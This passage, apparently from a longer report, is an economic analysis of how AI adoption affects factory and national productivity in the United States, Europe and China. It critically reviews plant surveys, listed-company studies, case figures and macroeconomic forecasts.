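An earlier study of an American car plant, which McElheran and colleagues cite, shows why these practices matter. Workers wrote recurring problems on whiteboards, and managers used the notes to fix each problem for everyone who did the same job. A plant that replaces such a system with automatic monitoring may lose information its sensors don't collect, such as a worker's observation that one supplier's bolts tend to stick.

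The researchers attributed about half of the TFP loss at older plants to worse management. They combined their estimate of the decline in these practices with results from a field experiment in Indian factories, which had measured how much good management raises TFP. They calculated that the decline alone would cut TFP at an older plant by 32 percent, compared with a total loss of 68 percent.

But percentage losses multiply, so they can't be compared in this way. A plant that loses 32 percent of its productivity keeps 68 percent, and other causes would have to remove more than half of that to bring it down to 32 percent. In logarithms, which can be added, management accounts for 0.40 of a total of 1.13, or about 35 percent. McElheran gave a figure of nearly one-third when she discussed the earlier version with MIT Sloan. That is still a large share, and a plant could avoid this part of the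 loss by continuing to hold its meetings.

### Why young firms did better

The comparison of firms between 2012 and 2017 shows the same pattern by age. The estimated effect of one standard deviation more AI use on TFP, in logarithms, was:

effect = 0.0790 − 0.0307 × ln(the firm's age in years)

The table applies this formula, and a similar one for later growth, to firms of different ages.

| Age of firm | Effect on TFP, 2012–17 | Effect on growth in sales per worker, 2017–21 |
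|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.1% |
| 13 years | 0 | +0.7% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4.0% | 0 |

Young firms have fewer established routines to disrupt and less old equipment to connect. However, the first comparison includes only firms operating in both 2012 and 2017. Young firms close more often than old ones, so the table probably leaves out more of their failures.

The loss also depended on a firm's strategy. One standard deviation more emphasis on new products and new markets reduced it from about 2.5 percent to about 1 percent. Trying to grow by cutting costs and prices did not reduce the loss. McElheran and colleagues suggest that AI benefits firms sooner when they can spread it over more output, and that firms winning customers through lower prices soon reach limits on how much more they can sell.

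Losses also varied with the type of production. In plants that make a few products in large volumes by continuous flow, the estimated loss was about half as large, and the researchers couldn't distinguish it from zero. These plants are more like steelworks and cement works than car factories, and a model's task is easier when production changes little from day to day.

If these patterns hold elsewhere, they could affect the comparison with China. China has many new factories and a large steel and cement industry, both of which should make the dip in productivity shallower. But many Chinese manufacturers compete on price, which did not reduce the dip in the United States.

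### Did the early adopters recover?

American firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. Firms whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had 0.8 percent more employment growth, while employment in the sector as a whole fell by 1.5 percent. Their revenue grew by an extra 0.5 percent and their sales per worker by an extra 0.3 percent.

These gains are much smaller than the earlier loss. A firm that lost about 2 percent of its TFP by 2017 and then gained 0.3 percent in sales per worker had probably not caught up by 2021, though the comparison is approximate because the two measures differ. The data show the start of a recovery, but not yet that the average adopter ended up ahead. McElheran and colleagues say they can't tell when the gains begin to exceed the losses, partly because they don't know what year each firm adopted AI and partly because their performance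 data end in 2022.

The later gains also reflect only the firms that survived. Suppose 100 firms of equal size adopt AI and two of them close as a result. If the other 98 each add 0.8 percent to their workforce, the researchers will record employment growth of 0.8 percent, although the original 100 firms together employ about 1.2 percent fewer people. The study doesn't report how many adopters closed because of AI. The researchers acknowledge that the long-run results could be less favorable than their estimates.

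### Gains at other plants in the company

AI may benefit a company's plants that didn't install it. A plant's labour productivity was about 40 percent higher for each standard deviation of AI use at the company's other plants. A model trained at one factory may be useful in another, and managers can pass on what they learned so that other plants avoid the same mistakes. If so, studying only the plant that installs AI understates the technology's benefit to the company.

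This is the least certain of the main results. The instrument is the number of other plants in the company that didn't report a lack of AI expertise, and a company with more plants will usually have more of these. The listed controls include whether a company has several plants but not how many, so some of the 40 percent may come from the general advantages of belonging to a very large company.

### Does the result apply to AI in 2026?

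The plants in the 2021 survey used machine vision, maintenance forecasts and similar systems. None had the large language models that arrived from late 2022, or agents that can design a diagnostic model in two hours. Newer tools should reduce the part of the dip that comes from building and adjusting a model, but they would do less to preserve a plant's whiteboards or decide where half-finished parts should wait. Agents that make installation easy could even make the dip more common, by letting poorly prepared plants adopt AI they would once have found too difficult.

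The most recent American study, *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), covers large companies as a whole. The researchers used a language model to read the annual reports of 510 companies from 2016 to 2025 and score their use of AI from 1 to 5. As companies moved from no AI to deep use, profit margins followed a J-curve, but revenue per employee showed no significant relationship with AI. Technology companies made up two-thirds of those with high scores, and the researchers don't claim that AI caused the differences. The study offers little evidence about factories, but it does show that clear productivity gains were still hard to find even among America's largest companies seven years after the firms in McElheran's panel were surveyed.

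### European firms

European researchers also have to separate AI's effect on productivity from the effect of the kind of company that buys it. In *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026) found that Italian firms that used AI were larger and more knowledge-intensive than other firms and had higher labour costs.

The largest recent study, *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), used annual surveys of about 12,000 firms in the European Union from 2019 to 2024. For each European firm, the researchers found the five most similar American firms in the same industry and size group. If most of the five used AI, they treated the European firm as an adopter, whether or not it used AI. They used American firms because those firms' decisions shouldn't depend on European conditions.

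By this method, AI raised labour productivity by about 4 percent and had no detectable effect on employment. Wages per employee were about 3 percent higher. Size made a large difference:

| Employees | Effect of AI on labour productivity |
|---|---|
| 5–9 | −6%, not significant |
| 10–49 | −4%, not significant |
| 50–249 | +4% |
| 250 or more | +8% |

Firms that spent more on training, software and data also saw larger productivity gains from AI. Each extra percentage point of assets spent on training was associated with a gain 5.9 percentage points larger, and each extra point spent on software and data with a gain 2.4 points larger.

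These results don't necessarily contradict the American ones, because extra equipment can raise labour productivity without raising TFP, as it largely did in American factories between 1909 and 1919. If capital's share of income is one-third, 12 percent more equipment per worker would produce the 4 percent gain. Aldasoro and colleagues believe something like this happened, mainly because they found higher productivity without job losses. Their survey also counts the analysis of large datasets as AI, while McElheran's team separated AI from ordinary predictive software. It covers hotels, builders and software companies as well as manufacturers, and there is no separate estimate for factories.

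Some of the 4 percent productivity gain may come from good management rather than AI. The researchers matched European firms to similar American ones partly by whether they innovate, how much they invest per employee and whether they formally track their performance. A European firm with these habits will therefore be matched mostly to American firms that use AI. But these habits probably raise productivity directly, and the main estimates don't adjust for innovation or performance tracking.

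Siedschlag and Duran (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity*, used Irish data from 2013 to 2024 to compare the change in productivity at firms that adopted AI with the change at similar firms that didn't. On average, the gains were small, arrived late and soon faded. Gains were larger and lasted longer at firms that used AI for marketing, business administration or computer security, and at those that automated routine office work with software. This gives some support to the American habit of starting in the office, where a company can add a tool without stopping a production line.

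Other European results suggest that having engineers matters. *Adoption of AI by Firms*, a review by Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer (2025), cites two studies of French firms. One found gains mainly among firms that developed their own AI. The other found that growth was more erratic among firms that bought AI from suppliers, though less so if they employed more IT engineers and technicians. Czarnitzki and his co-authors had earlier used German survey data from 2018 and an instrumental variable to show that AI raised firms' sales and value added. Across several OECD countries, firms that used AI had 4 to 15 percent higher labour productivity, but the gap narrowed once researchers allowed for firms' other digital technology, much as it did in the American plants.

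### What a factory trial would need to measure

Randomised experiments avoid many of these problems because they assign the technology at random. Those that Czarnitzki and colleagues review involve tasks such as programming, writing and consulting. In one, programmers with an AI assistant finished a task 56 percent faster than those without. These results are reliable for the task, but they don't include the costs that McElheran's team found in factories, such as half-finished parts waiting in front of the next machine.

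A trial in factories would have to assign AI to whole plants or production lines. A company with 20 similar plants could choose ten at random to get a model this year and install it in the other ten next year. Suppose that scrap fell from 5 to 4 percent in the first ten plants this year, and from 5 to 4.6 percent in the other ten. The model would have reduced scrap by 0.6 percentage points, since the other 0.4 points of the drop would have happened without it.

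The trial would also have to run for more than six months, or it might record only the dip, but once the second ten plants had their models, there would be no group left for comparison. The average result would also depend on how well the company had prepared its plants, which is why McElheran and colleagues doubt that even random assignment would give a realistic average for AI itself. The company could learn more by giving some plants only the model and others the model plus extra training and a rule that the daily meetings continue.

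## What AI has done to productivity in Chinese factories

The main estimates for China use data from listed companies, which have to publish their accounts, rather than surveys of individual plants. Several studies find that AI raised total factor productivity, but one of the most detailed finds that AI usually lowered it. That study found a smaller drop in technical fields where AI was already well established.

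### Readiness matters

*Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (Zeng, Wang and Sun, 2025) covers more than 3,000 listed Chinese companies in all industries from 2016 to 2022. It examines whether AI raises productivity more in fields where others have already worked out how to apply it. The paper uses patents to measure this "domain AI readiness".

Patent offices sort inventions into narrow technical fields, such as parts for machine tools, and one invention can belong to several. A patent listed under both machine tools and an AI field is a sign that someone has combined the two. Each year the researchers ranked the fields by how often they shared a patent with AI. The top tenth scored 1, the next tenth 0.9 and so on down to 0.1, while fields that never appeared with AI scored 0. A company's readiness is the average score of its own patents:

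readiness = the sum, over all fields, of (the field's share of the company's patents × the field's score)

A company with one patent in a field that scores 0.8, six in a field that scores 0.5 and three in a field that scores 0.6 would have a readiness of 0.56. The average in the sample was 0.48.

Patents play no part in the measure of AI capability. For that, the researchers added up standardised scores for the number of AI words in management's section of the annual report, the value of AI-related assets in the accounts, and the share of job advertisements that asked for AI skills. They then estimated:

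next year's productivity = *a* × capability + *b* × readiness + *c* × (capability × readiness) + other factors

The other factors include everything about a company that stays the same over time, so the estimate compares each company with itself in other years. A one-point increase in AI capability, about 1.6 standard deviations, changes productivity by *a* + *c* × readiness. The table shows this change, calculated from the study's estimates and converted from logarithms to percentages.

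| Readiness | Effect on revenue per employee | Effect on TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.9% | −2.9% |
| 0.48 (average) | −1.7% | −2.2% |
| 1 | −0.2% | −1.4% |

AI did less damage in fields that were ready for it, but even at full readiness, its estimated effect is roughly zero on revenue per employee and slightly negative on TFP. These estimates don't support Zeng and colleagues' claim that the overall effect is positive at high readiness.

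Companies that adopted AI late gained more from it. The researchers compared companies that recruited AI specialists in 2016 or 2017 with companies that didn't. Among those that didn't, an extra point of AI capability at full readiness raised revenue per employee by about 2.7 percent and TFP by about 1 percent. Among the early recruiters, readiness made no detectable difference. The "late" group also includes companies that never hired an AI specialist, so the comparison is a rough guide to the benefits of waiting.

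### Local policies as a test of cause

A company might invest in AI because it is in trouble or has money to spare, and either would distort the estimates. Zeng and colleagues therefore used provincial AI policies as an instrumental variable. They found 1,343 such policies from 2016 to 2022, many of which would have offered subsidies or tax cuts, and assumed that the policies led companies to invest in AI for reasons unrelated to the companies' own prospects.

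With this method, both the benefit of readiness and the harm from AI became 10 to 20 times larger. One more point of AI capability now cut TFP by about 69 percent at zero readiness and 7 percent at full readiness. Like the 44 percent loss estimated for American plants, these figures are extrapolations, because even the largest differences in policy between provinces changed a company's AI capability by only about a tenth of a point. The instrument is also fairly weak, scoring about 8 on a standard test of strength for which economists usually want at least 10.

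To check the instrument, the researchers looked at companies with no AI staff or AI assets. Productivity at these companies had no detectable connection with the policies, as one would expect if the policies affect it only through AI. But the check used about a quarter of the sample, while the study's summary figures imply that at most 3 percent of observations had no AI assets, so it is hard to know which companies the check covered.

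### What this means for domain-specific models

The study gives some support to the Chinese emphasis on models for particular industries. Readiness helped when a company's existing fields moved closer to AI, but made no detectable difference when the company shifted its patents towards fields that were already close. A cement maker would therefore benefit more from progress in AI for cement than from moving into a field that is already close to AI. Readiness can also change quickly. Parts for machine tools rose from near the bottom of the ranking in 2016 to the top tenth in 2022, faster than any other field.

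Zeng and colleagues advise companies in unready fields to wait. Waiting may be sensible for one company, but it can't work if they all do it, because companies file about 71 percent of the AI patents that make a field ready. Research institutes file another 22 percent, and when they patented more in a field, companies also patented more in it over the next two years. This suggests that a government could help an unready industry more by paying for research than by setting adoption targets.

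However, the study doesn't compare domain-specific models with general-purpose ones. A patent shows that someone has combined AI with kilns, but not that a working model is for sale or would suit a particular plant. The data end in 2022, before language models and agents could do much of the adapting.

### When computers and websites count as AI

The measure of AI capability is a bigger problem because it also counts other digital technology. Its list of AI words for annual reports includes "mobile payment" and "digital technology". Its AI assets include computers, servers, software and websites, and its AI jobs include some that mention drones, smart parking or welding robots. The assets work out to an average of about 200 million yuan ($28 million) per company, far more than most companies can have spent on AI by 2022. A carmaker that replaced its office computers would score higher on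 this measure even if it used no AI models. Some of the losses may therefore come from spending on ordinary computing equipment.

Many studies of listed Chinese companies rely on annual reports, which are convenient because they are public and cover many years. For example, *Digital Transformation and the Restructuring of Employment* (Cheng, 2025) built an index of digitalisation from the text of these reports and found that more digital companies advertised fewer manual and routine jobs, especially in manufacturing. But companies write the reports partly to impress investors and officials, and a company that sells face-recognition software will use the same words as one that inspects car doors with AI.

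Errors of this kind can make AI look worse or better than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 manufacturers use AI in production and it raises their productivity by 5 percent. Forty of the 100 mention AI in their reports, but only 15 of those 40 use it. Comparing companies that mention AI with the rest would show a gain of only about 1.5 percent, because most of the companies that mention AI don't use it and a few that do use it are in the other group. Now suppose AI has no effect, but companies tend to mention it after a good year, when their productivity is 3 percent higher. The same comparison would show a gain of 3 percent.

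Job advertisements and asset values are better evidence because they involve spending money. None of the three measures shows whether a model controls a kiln or answers customers' questions.

### Studies that find gains

Wang, Sun and Xu studied 938 listed manufacturers from 2011 to 2020 and found that AI significantly raised their total factor productivity (TFP). Their sample fits the question better than Zeng and colleagues' sample, which includes banks, hotels and software companies. *The sustainability payoff of AI* (Jian, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also found higher TFP, using listed companies from 2011 to 2023. Both studies compared changes at companies that adopted AI with changes at other companies. This removes permanent differences between the two groups, but if the adopters were already improving faster, the studies would overstate AI's effect.

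Physical results are harder to exaggerate in an annual report than the use of AI. Houde and Wang, in *AI Adoption and Carbon Intensity*, found that Chinese firms' carbon intensity fell after they adopted AI, particularly at large firms and in sectors with high emissions. Adoption was also associated with higher productivity, better energy management and more efficient use of inventory. This fits what engineers expect in steel and cement, where a model saves money mainly by saving fuel. But a company that installs a model may also be replacing an old furnace, which would cut emissions even without AI.

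Researchers can also use official pilot projects instead of relying on what companies say about themselves. In *Going green and profitable*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues matched manufacturers in China's smart-manufacturing pilots with similar companies outside them, and linked the pilots to more green innovation and higher profits. The researchers knew that something had happened in the pilot factories, but it wasn't necessarily AI, because smart manufacturing also covers sensors, networks and ordinary automation. The higher profits could also include any public money that came with pilot status. Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can see. If officials picked a company because they knew it was about to open an excellent new plant, its match would be a poor comparison.

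### Savings reported by individual plants

Figures from single plants look more concrete, but few of them come with enough information to judge.

| Where | Reported result | Who measured it | Baseline | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed factory in Guangdong | Repair rate down 20%, over 1 million yuan saved a year | Not stated; reported by Huawei | Not stated | Not stated |
| Car headlight factory | Time per bin cut from 105 to 28 seconds | Apparently JAKA, the robot's maker | An earlier time, probably the robot's own | Not stated |
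| Blast furnace using the Shenyang system | 11 kg less coke per tonne of iron | The steelmaker | The same furnace in the previous six months | Not deducted |
| Midea, all operations | 160 million yuan saved in 2024 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Luong uses the Guangdong figures to illustrate how factory data improve AI. They come from a speech at a Shanghai trade event by the chief marketing officer of Huawei's wireless business, according to Huawei's *5G-A Powers All-Scenario IoT to Enable Intelligent Connections for All* (2025). Huawei sells the kind of network the factory used. It's also unclear what a 20 percent fall in "equipment repair rates" means. It could mean that the factory makes equipment and now has fewer faulty units to repair, since the cameras inspect products, or that its own machines break down less often. The saving of 1 million yuan is about the cost of employing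 12 Chinese factory workers for a year, which is plausible for an inspection system but doesn't show whether the system paid for itself.

JAKA's wheeled humanoid robot picks items out of tightly stacked bins. The company's head of solutions told Xinhua that the time per bin at a headlight factory fell from 105 to 28 seconds "after on-site iteration". This wording suggests that 105 seconds was the robot's time when it arrived, not a worker's. If so, the figures show how much JAKA improved its robot, but not whether the robot is faster than a worker. The factory would also produce more headlights only if this step had been holding up the rest of the line.

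The blast furnace result reported by Chu and colleagues is the most useful of the four because it gives a physical quantity and a clear baseline, although there was no comparison furnace. Large steel projects are often harder to judge because they install many systems at once. GSMA's *5G based Smart Iron Steel Project of Liuzhou Steel Group* (2022) describes eleven uses that the steelmaker launched with China Mobile and Huawei, combining 5G, cloud computing and AI. Even a perfect before-and-after comparison would measure the project's combined effect, without isolating the contribution of AI.

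A large company's savings can also sound more impressive than they are. Liuzhou Steel can produce 23 million tonnes a year, so saving 1 yuan per tonne would be worth 23 times the Guangdong figure. *Fewer Than One in 10 Chinese Firms Translate AI Adoption Into Productivity* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Midea, the appliance maker, deployed more than 68 AI agents and saved 160 million yuan. That was about 0.04 percent of its revenue that year, which was 409.1 billion yuan.

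None of these figures includes losses during installation. A plant manager told iChongqing that his factory needed six months of training and refining its models to reach the precise control it has now. A comparison of the old system with the finished one leaves out any extra scrap a plant produces during such a period.

### Why showcase plants overstate the average

Governments and suppliers publicise the projects that went well, which can make AI look more effective than it is. Suppose 1,000 plants adopt a model that has no effect on average. Their productivity still changes for other reasons, with an average change of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percent. If officials choose the 50 plants that improved most as examples, those plants will show an average gain of about 21 percent.

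Part of that gain would also be temporary, because a plant may have had a good year by winning a large order or having no breakdowns. If luck accounted for half of the variation between plants, the same 50 plants would be only about 10 percent ahead once their luck returned to normal. Officials who measure the gain in the year they choose the plants will record the higher figure.

Showcase plants also have advantages that ordinary plants lack. China's flagship factories receive expert guidance, and companies tend to put new models in their newest buildings, with their best engineers. The gains at these plants may be real, but an ordinary supplier couldn't expect the same gains from the model alone.

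Zhang describes how Wuxi Lead Intelligent Equipment, which makes machinery for battery factories, used AI for quality control and reached 99.7 percent accuracy in detecting defects. Its share of the global market rose from 5.8 to 9.1 percent in a year. Better inspection may have helped, but one improvement doesn't usually raise a company's market share that much, and the company was also spending 14 percent of its revenue on research and development.

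### Companies that saw little return

Surveys of a wider range of companies are less encouraging. The consulting firm Accenture surveyed 163 Chinese firms in seven industries for a 2025 report, which Zhang summarises. Only 9 percent were getting significant value from AI in productivity, revenue or profit, and 21 percent were able to expand it beyond pilot projects. A third had reorganised their work around it. The 9 percent is about 15 firms, so even if the sample was random, the true share could be anywhere from 5 to 13 percent. "Significant value" is also a demanding standard, and firms that didn't meet it may still have gained something. Accenture sells advice on using AI, which gives it a reason to emphasise how many companies need help.

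PwC, a rival consulting firm, reached what looks like the opposite result. In its *Empowered by Intelligence, Bound for Innovation* (2026), 65 percent of Chinese companies said AI had improved their employees' productivity to a large or very large extent, compared with 41 percent of companies outside PwC's group of global leaders. Sixty percent of the Chinese companies said AI had greatly reduced energy use or waste, compared with 19 percent of the non-leaders.

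But the same survey found that Chinese companies were well behind the global leaders in tracking what AI does for their business, and that many of their projects never got past the pilot stage. Executives who haven't measured the effect can only give their impression of it. A manager could also truthfully report a large improvement from a pilot on one production line that barely changed the company's total output. These two factors may explain much of the gap between 65 and 9 percent. Both surveys cover many industries, so neither gives a figure for factories.

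*China's AI growth continues, with adoption gradually shifting toward industrial applications* (Zhu, 2026) also describes factory AI as at an early stage, limited mainly by data and engineering.

### Does China have a J-curve?

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that American manufacturers lost productivity after adopting AI, and that the early adopters later began to grow faster. One study of Chinese manufacturers also found an initial loss, but other studies contradict that finding.

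Zeng and colleagues found that, at average readiness, one standard deviation more AI capability was associated with TFP about 1.4 percent lower the following year, almost the same as the 1.33 percent loss in American plants. The figures are this close partly by coincidence, since the two studies define AI so differently, but both suggest a small loss for the typical adopter. The results also depended on established practices and old equipment in the American plants, and on the state of the technical field in China. Cheng's finding that companies that are more digital advertise fewer manual jobs is also consistent with the job cuts at American plants.

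Zeng and colleagues measure productivity only one year ahead, so they can't show whether companies recovered later, which would be the second half of the J-curve. The early adopters in their study, who had the most time to recover, gained less from readiness than the other companies.

Two other Chinese results conflict with the American dip. Wang et al. and Jian et al. both found average gains in TFP. Houde and Wang found more efficient use of inventory, whereas American plants accumulated half-finished goods.

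Differences in the samples could explain part of this. Listed Chinese companies are larger than the typical plant McElheran and colleagues studied and can raise money more easily. In Europe, firms with at least 250 employees gained the most from AI. The periods also differ. A study that runs from 2011 to 2023 can include both the dip and the recovery, so its average could be positive even if every company lost productivity at first.

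But Zeng and colleagues also used listed Chinese companies, and they found losses. The sample therefore can't fully explain why results differ, and how researchers define AI and choose their comparison must matter too. Results from China and the United States are closer when the data are similar. Zeng and colleagues found a near-zero effect on revenue per employee in the most ready fields, and Yu and colleagues found much the same from large American companies' annual reports.

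Small suppliers remain the largest gap in the Chinese evidence. Most manufacturers will never be listed on a stock exchange, and small ones have little in common with a listed company like Midea. In Europe, firms with fewer than 50 employees showed no detectable gain. If the same is true in China, most Chinese factories will probably gain less than listed companies have.

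## From gains in factories to national productivity

If AI raised productivity by 5 percent in every Chinese factory, China as a whole would gain much less, because factories make up only a quarter of its economy. Economists usually scale up such gains with a result that Charles Hulten proved in 1978:

national TFP growth ≈ the sum, over all industries, of (the industry's sales ÷ GDP) × (the industry's TFP growth)

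An industry's Domar weight is the ratio of its sales to GDP. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) derives the same rule for an industry that produces AI. Domar weights add up to more than 1, since a carmaker's sales include the value of steel that a mill has already sold. This double counting is deliberate, because cheaper steel also makes cars cheaper.

Economists can also weight each industry's productivity gain by its share of value added, as long as they measure the gain relative to value added too. A plant that turns $75 of materials into $100 of goods adds $25 of value. If it saves $1, that is 1 percent of its sales or 4 percent of its value added, and the country gains $1 by either method.

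Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to the tasks that make up each job. In simplified form:

national TFP gain ≈ share of the economy affected × share of its tasks that use AI × cost saving per task

He estimated a gain of about 0.07 percent a year for the United States, one of the lowest estimates in a review by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Other economists estimated 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year, partly because they assumed that AI could help with more of each industry's work.

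The formula works best for small changes because large ones would alter the industry shares it relies on. It leaves out new products and any losses while a plant installs a system. It also assumes that workers whose tasks disappear find other work, and that demand is strong enough to employ them.

### The two countries compared

The example below uses illustrative savings over ten years. "Office services" means finance, telecommunications, IT, media and professional services. These make up about a quarter of the American economy (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*). The 15 percent share for China is an assumption.

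Suppose that in both countries AI helps with 30 percent of office tasks and cuts their cost by 30 percent, a gain of 9 percent for the sector. Suppose also that in factories it helps with 10 percent of tasks and cuts their cost by 20 percent, a gain of 2 percent.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing's share of the economy | 25% | 11% |
| Office services' share | 15% | 25% |
| National gain from manufacturing | 0.50% | 0.22% |
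| National gain from office services | 1.35% | 2.25% |
| Total | 1.85% | 2.47% |

Manufacturing makes up about as large a share of China's economy as office services do of America's. Chinese factories alone would therefore need the same 9 percent productivity gain as American offices to raise national productivity by as much. With a saving of 20 percent per task, AI would have to help with 45 percent of factory work.

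China could match the American total with a smaller gain in its factories, because its offices gain too. If American factories still gained 2 percent, Chinese factories would need to gain 4.5 percent. If factories in both countries gained equally, the totals would match at 6.4 percent. These are averages for the whole sector, so if only half of Chinese manufacturing used AI, that half would need to gain 9 percent to bring the average to 4.5. The detailed plant and company studies found small losses for typical adopters in both countries.

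Savings on fuel and materials could close the gap more easily. Suppose Chinese manufacturers' sales are three times their value added, so their Domar weight is 0.75. The 0.62-point gap in the table would disappear if they saved an extra 0.8 percent of sales and American manufacturers didn't. If coke cost $250 a tonne, the blast furnace that used 11 kilograms less coke per tonne of iron would save about $2.75 per tonne of iron. That would be 0.6 percent of sales if the iron were worth $450 a tonne. Few factories burn as much fuel as a steelworks, but many waste material.

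### Which assumption matters most

Doubling any of the three factors doubles the estimated gain in national productivity, so the least certain factor adds the most uncertainty to the estimate. Statisticians know manufacturing's share of each economy fairly well. Estimates of the saving per task range from 14 percent in customer service to 56 percent in coding, and forecasts of how much firms will use AI vary even more.

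In *AI Meets Trade*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) estimated AI's effects on OECD members, a group of mostly rich countries, and on other large economies. They forecast that between 2 and 60 percent of firms will use AI intensively by 2034, depending on the country and how fast AI spreads. When they assumed every country adopted AI at the American rate, the smallest gains in labour productivity rose from about 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points a year. Differences in adoption mattered more than differences in industry mix.

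China's adoption rate is particularly uncertain. The study's standard method, which predicts adoption from digital infrastructure, skills and innovation, gave China a very low rate, but several less formal surveys put Chinese adoption about 50 percent above the American level. The researchers ran their estimates with both rates and mostly report the results for the higher one.

Raising adoption also tends to lower the average saving, because firms generally start with the most profitable uses. Jones and Tonetti show that if a firm automates a task when a machine costs exactly as much as a worker, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. If a Chinese plant installs a model to satisfy an official, and its volume is barely high enough for the model to break even, it raises the second factor in Acemoglu's formula but adds almost nothing to the national gain.

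### What economists forecast

*AI Meets Trade* estimates that AI will add 0.4 to 1 percentage point a year to growth in real income per person in China over the next decade. The range for the United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg as a group is 0.4 to 1.2 points. The estimate for China assumes that Chinese firms adopt AI 50 percent more than American firms do. In the study, an economy like China's needs a large lead in adoption to come close to the American gains.

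Goldman Sachs forecast a wider gap between the two countries. After DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, the bank's economists expected Chinese firms to adopt generative AI sooner than previously forecast. But they lowered the boost they expected to China's GDP over ten years from 9 to 8 percent, compared with 15 percent for the United States. Farming, manufacturing and construction trades account for about half of Chinese jobs and 19 percent of American ones. Finance and professional services account for less than 3 percent of jobs in China and 14 percent in the United States.

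Rich countries with large manufacturing sectors show a similar pattern. In the G7 study, AI adds 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity in Japan and Italy, and 0.4 to 1.3 points in the United States and Britain. For the United States, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) estimates up to 0.9 points a year of TFP growth from 65 industries. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (2025), a review that draws on OECD work, gives a range of 0.3 to 0.7 points.

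Many of these forecasts share authors and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The OECD economists also leave out most of what AI might do in a factory. They start from experiments with language models in office work, and measure exposure by whether such a model, or software built on it, could speed up a task. *AI Meets Trade* excludes robots and assumes that AI doesn't reduce the materials a factory uses. In the materials example above, that assumption would remove the whole saving that let China catch up. These forecasts are good evidence that language models will help offices more than factories, but they provide little evidence about AI's effect on furnace control or inspection.

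Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expect richer countries to gain more from AI. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, found that the boost to growth in advanced economies could be more than twice that in low-income ones. In the model that Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) present in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, advanced economies adopt AI early and immediately grow faster, while emerging economies adopt it later and at first grow more slowly because capital becomes more expensive. China is hard to place in either study because it has the income of an emerging economy but one of the world's strongest AI industries.

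### A simulation in which China catches up

Qian and Liu (2025), of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, reached a more favourable conclusion for China in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*. They simulated both economies over 20 years with five models. In these simulations, the United States keeps its lead when AI assists people, but China narrows the gap and could overtake it when AI produces things by itself.

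In the first case, AI takes 15 percent of each country's capital and makes people more productive. The boost is:

output multiplier = 1 + *g* × (AI's capital ÷ people's capital)⁰·³⁵ × (1 + 0.2 × *s*)⁰·³⁵

Here *s* is AI's level of capability, which rises from near 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve. Qian and Liu set *g* at 0.55, based on the experiment that found a 56 percent gain in coding, and apply it to all work, from farming to surgery. With this value, the equation puts each country's gain at about 23 percent once AI is mature, net of the output lost by moving capital to AI. Using the 14 percent gain from customer service instead would cut that to about 1 percent. The coding experiment therefore determines the size of the gain in this model, but it has little influence on which country leads, because *g* is the same for both.

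The speed of diffusion differs between the countries but hardly matters. Qian and Liu based China's speed on the spread of the internet there from 2001 to 2011, which gave a growth rate of 0.38 for *s*. They chose 0.30 for the United States because fewer American organisations were using generative AI.

China's catch-up comes from a different equation, in which AI agents work independently and their output is added to people's:

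AI's output = *e* × (number of agents)ᵃ × [AI's capital × (1 + 0.2 × *s*)]¹⁻ᵃ

The exponent *a* is labour's share of income, about 0.59. In this equation, the entire rise in AI's capability adds at most 8 percent to AI's output. Giving China the American diffusion rate would change its AI output by less than half a percent in any year, while halving the number of Chinese agents would cut that output by a third.

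Qian and Liu start with 149.5 million agents in China and 44.5 million in the United States. They calculated the Chinese figure by multiplying the number of people who used generative AI by the share of survey respondents whose organisations used it regularly. A clerk who asks a chatbot to improve a letter therefore counts as an extra worker who produces goods independently.

The other main number is *e*, the efficiency of AI. Qian and Liu calculated what people would have produced in 2019 with the efficiency they had in 2010, and credited AI with the rest of that year's GDP. By this method, AI produced about 41 percent of China's GDP and 29 percent of America's in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. Nearly all of the output credited to AI must have come from better machinery, education and management, and from people moving to more productive jobs.

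With these settings, and 15 percent of capital going to AI in both countries, the United States is still slightly ahead after 20 years, with output of about $21.4 trillion to China's $20.8 trillion. If China's AI efficiency rose to the American level, its output would reach about $26 trillion and overtake that of the United States. Qian and Liu justify that rise by pointing out that Chinese models had nearly caught up on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. But elsewhere in the paper they assign only 5 percent of China's capital to AI. With that share, China would stay behind at about $20 trillion even after the efficiency gain.

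The simulation has no separate manufacturing sector. Its only link to factories is the number of industrial robots installed each year. Qian and Liu use these figures to argue that growth in China's supply of agents will speed up while growth in America's slows, but American installations grew again in 2025. The simulation's result, that China would gain a great deal if AI could replace workers and China had more of it, is close to what the simulation assumes.

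### When goods get cheaper

If AI makes goods cheaper and people don't buy many more of them, manufacturing's share of the economy shrinks. Suppose factories earn 25 of every 100 yuan in an economy. If their prices fall by 10 percent and they sell 5 percent more, they earn 23.6 yuan, or about 24 percent of the new total. People have more goods, but the next gain in factory productivity will raise national productivity slightly less. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who explained how slow-growing industries can come to dominate an economy. The study of 65 American industries found that the effect stays small if buyers readily switch to the cheaper goods, or if workers and capital can easily move between industries.

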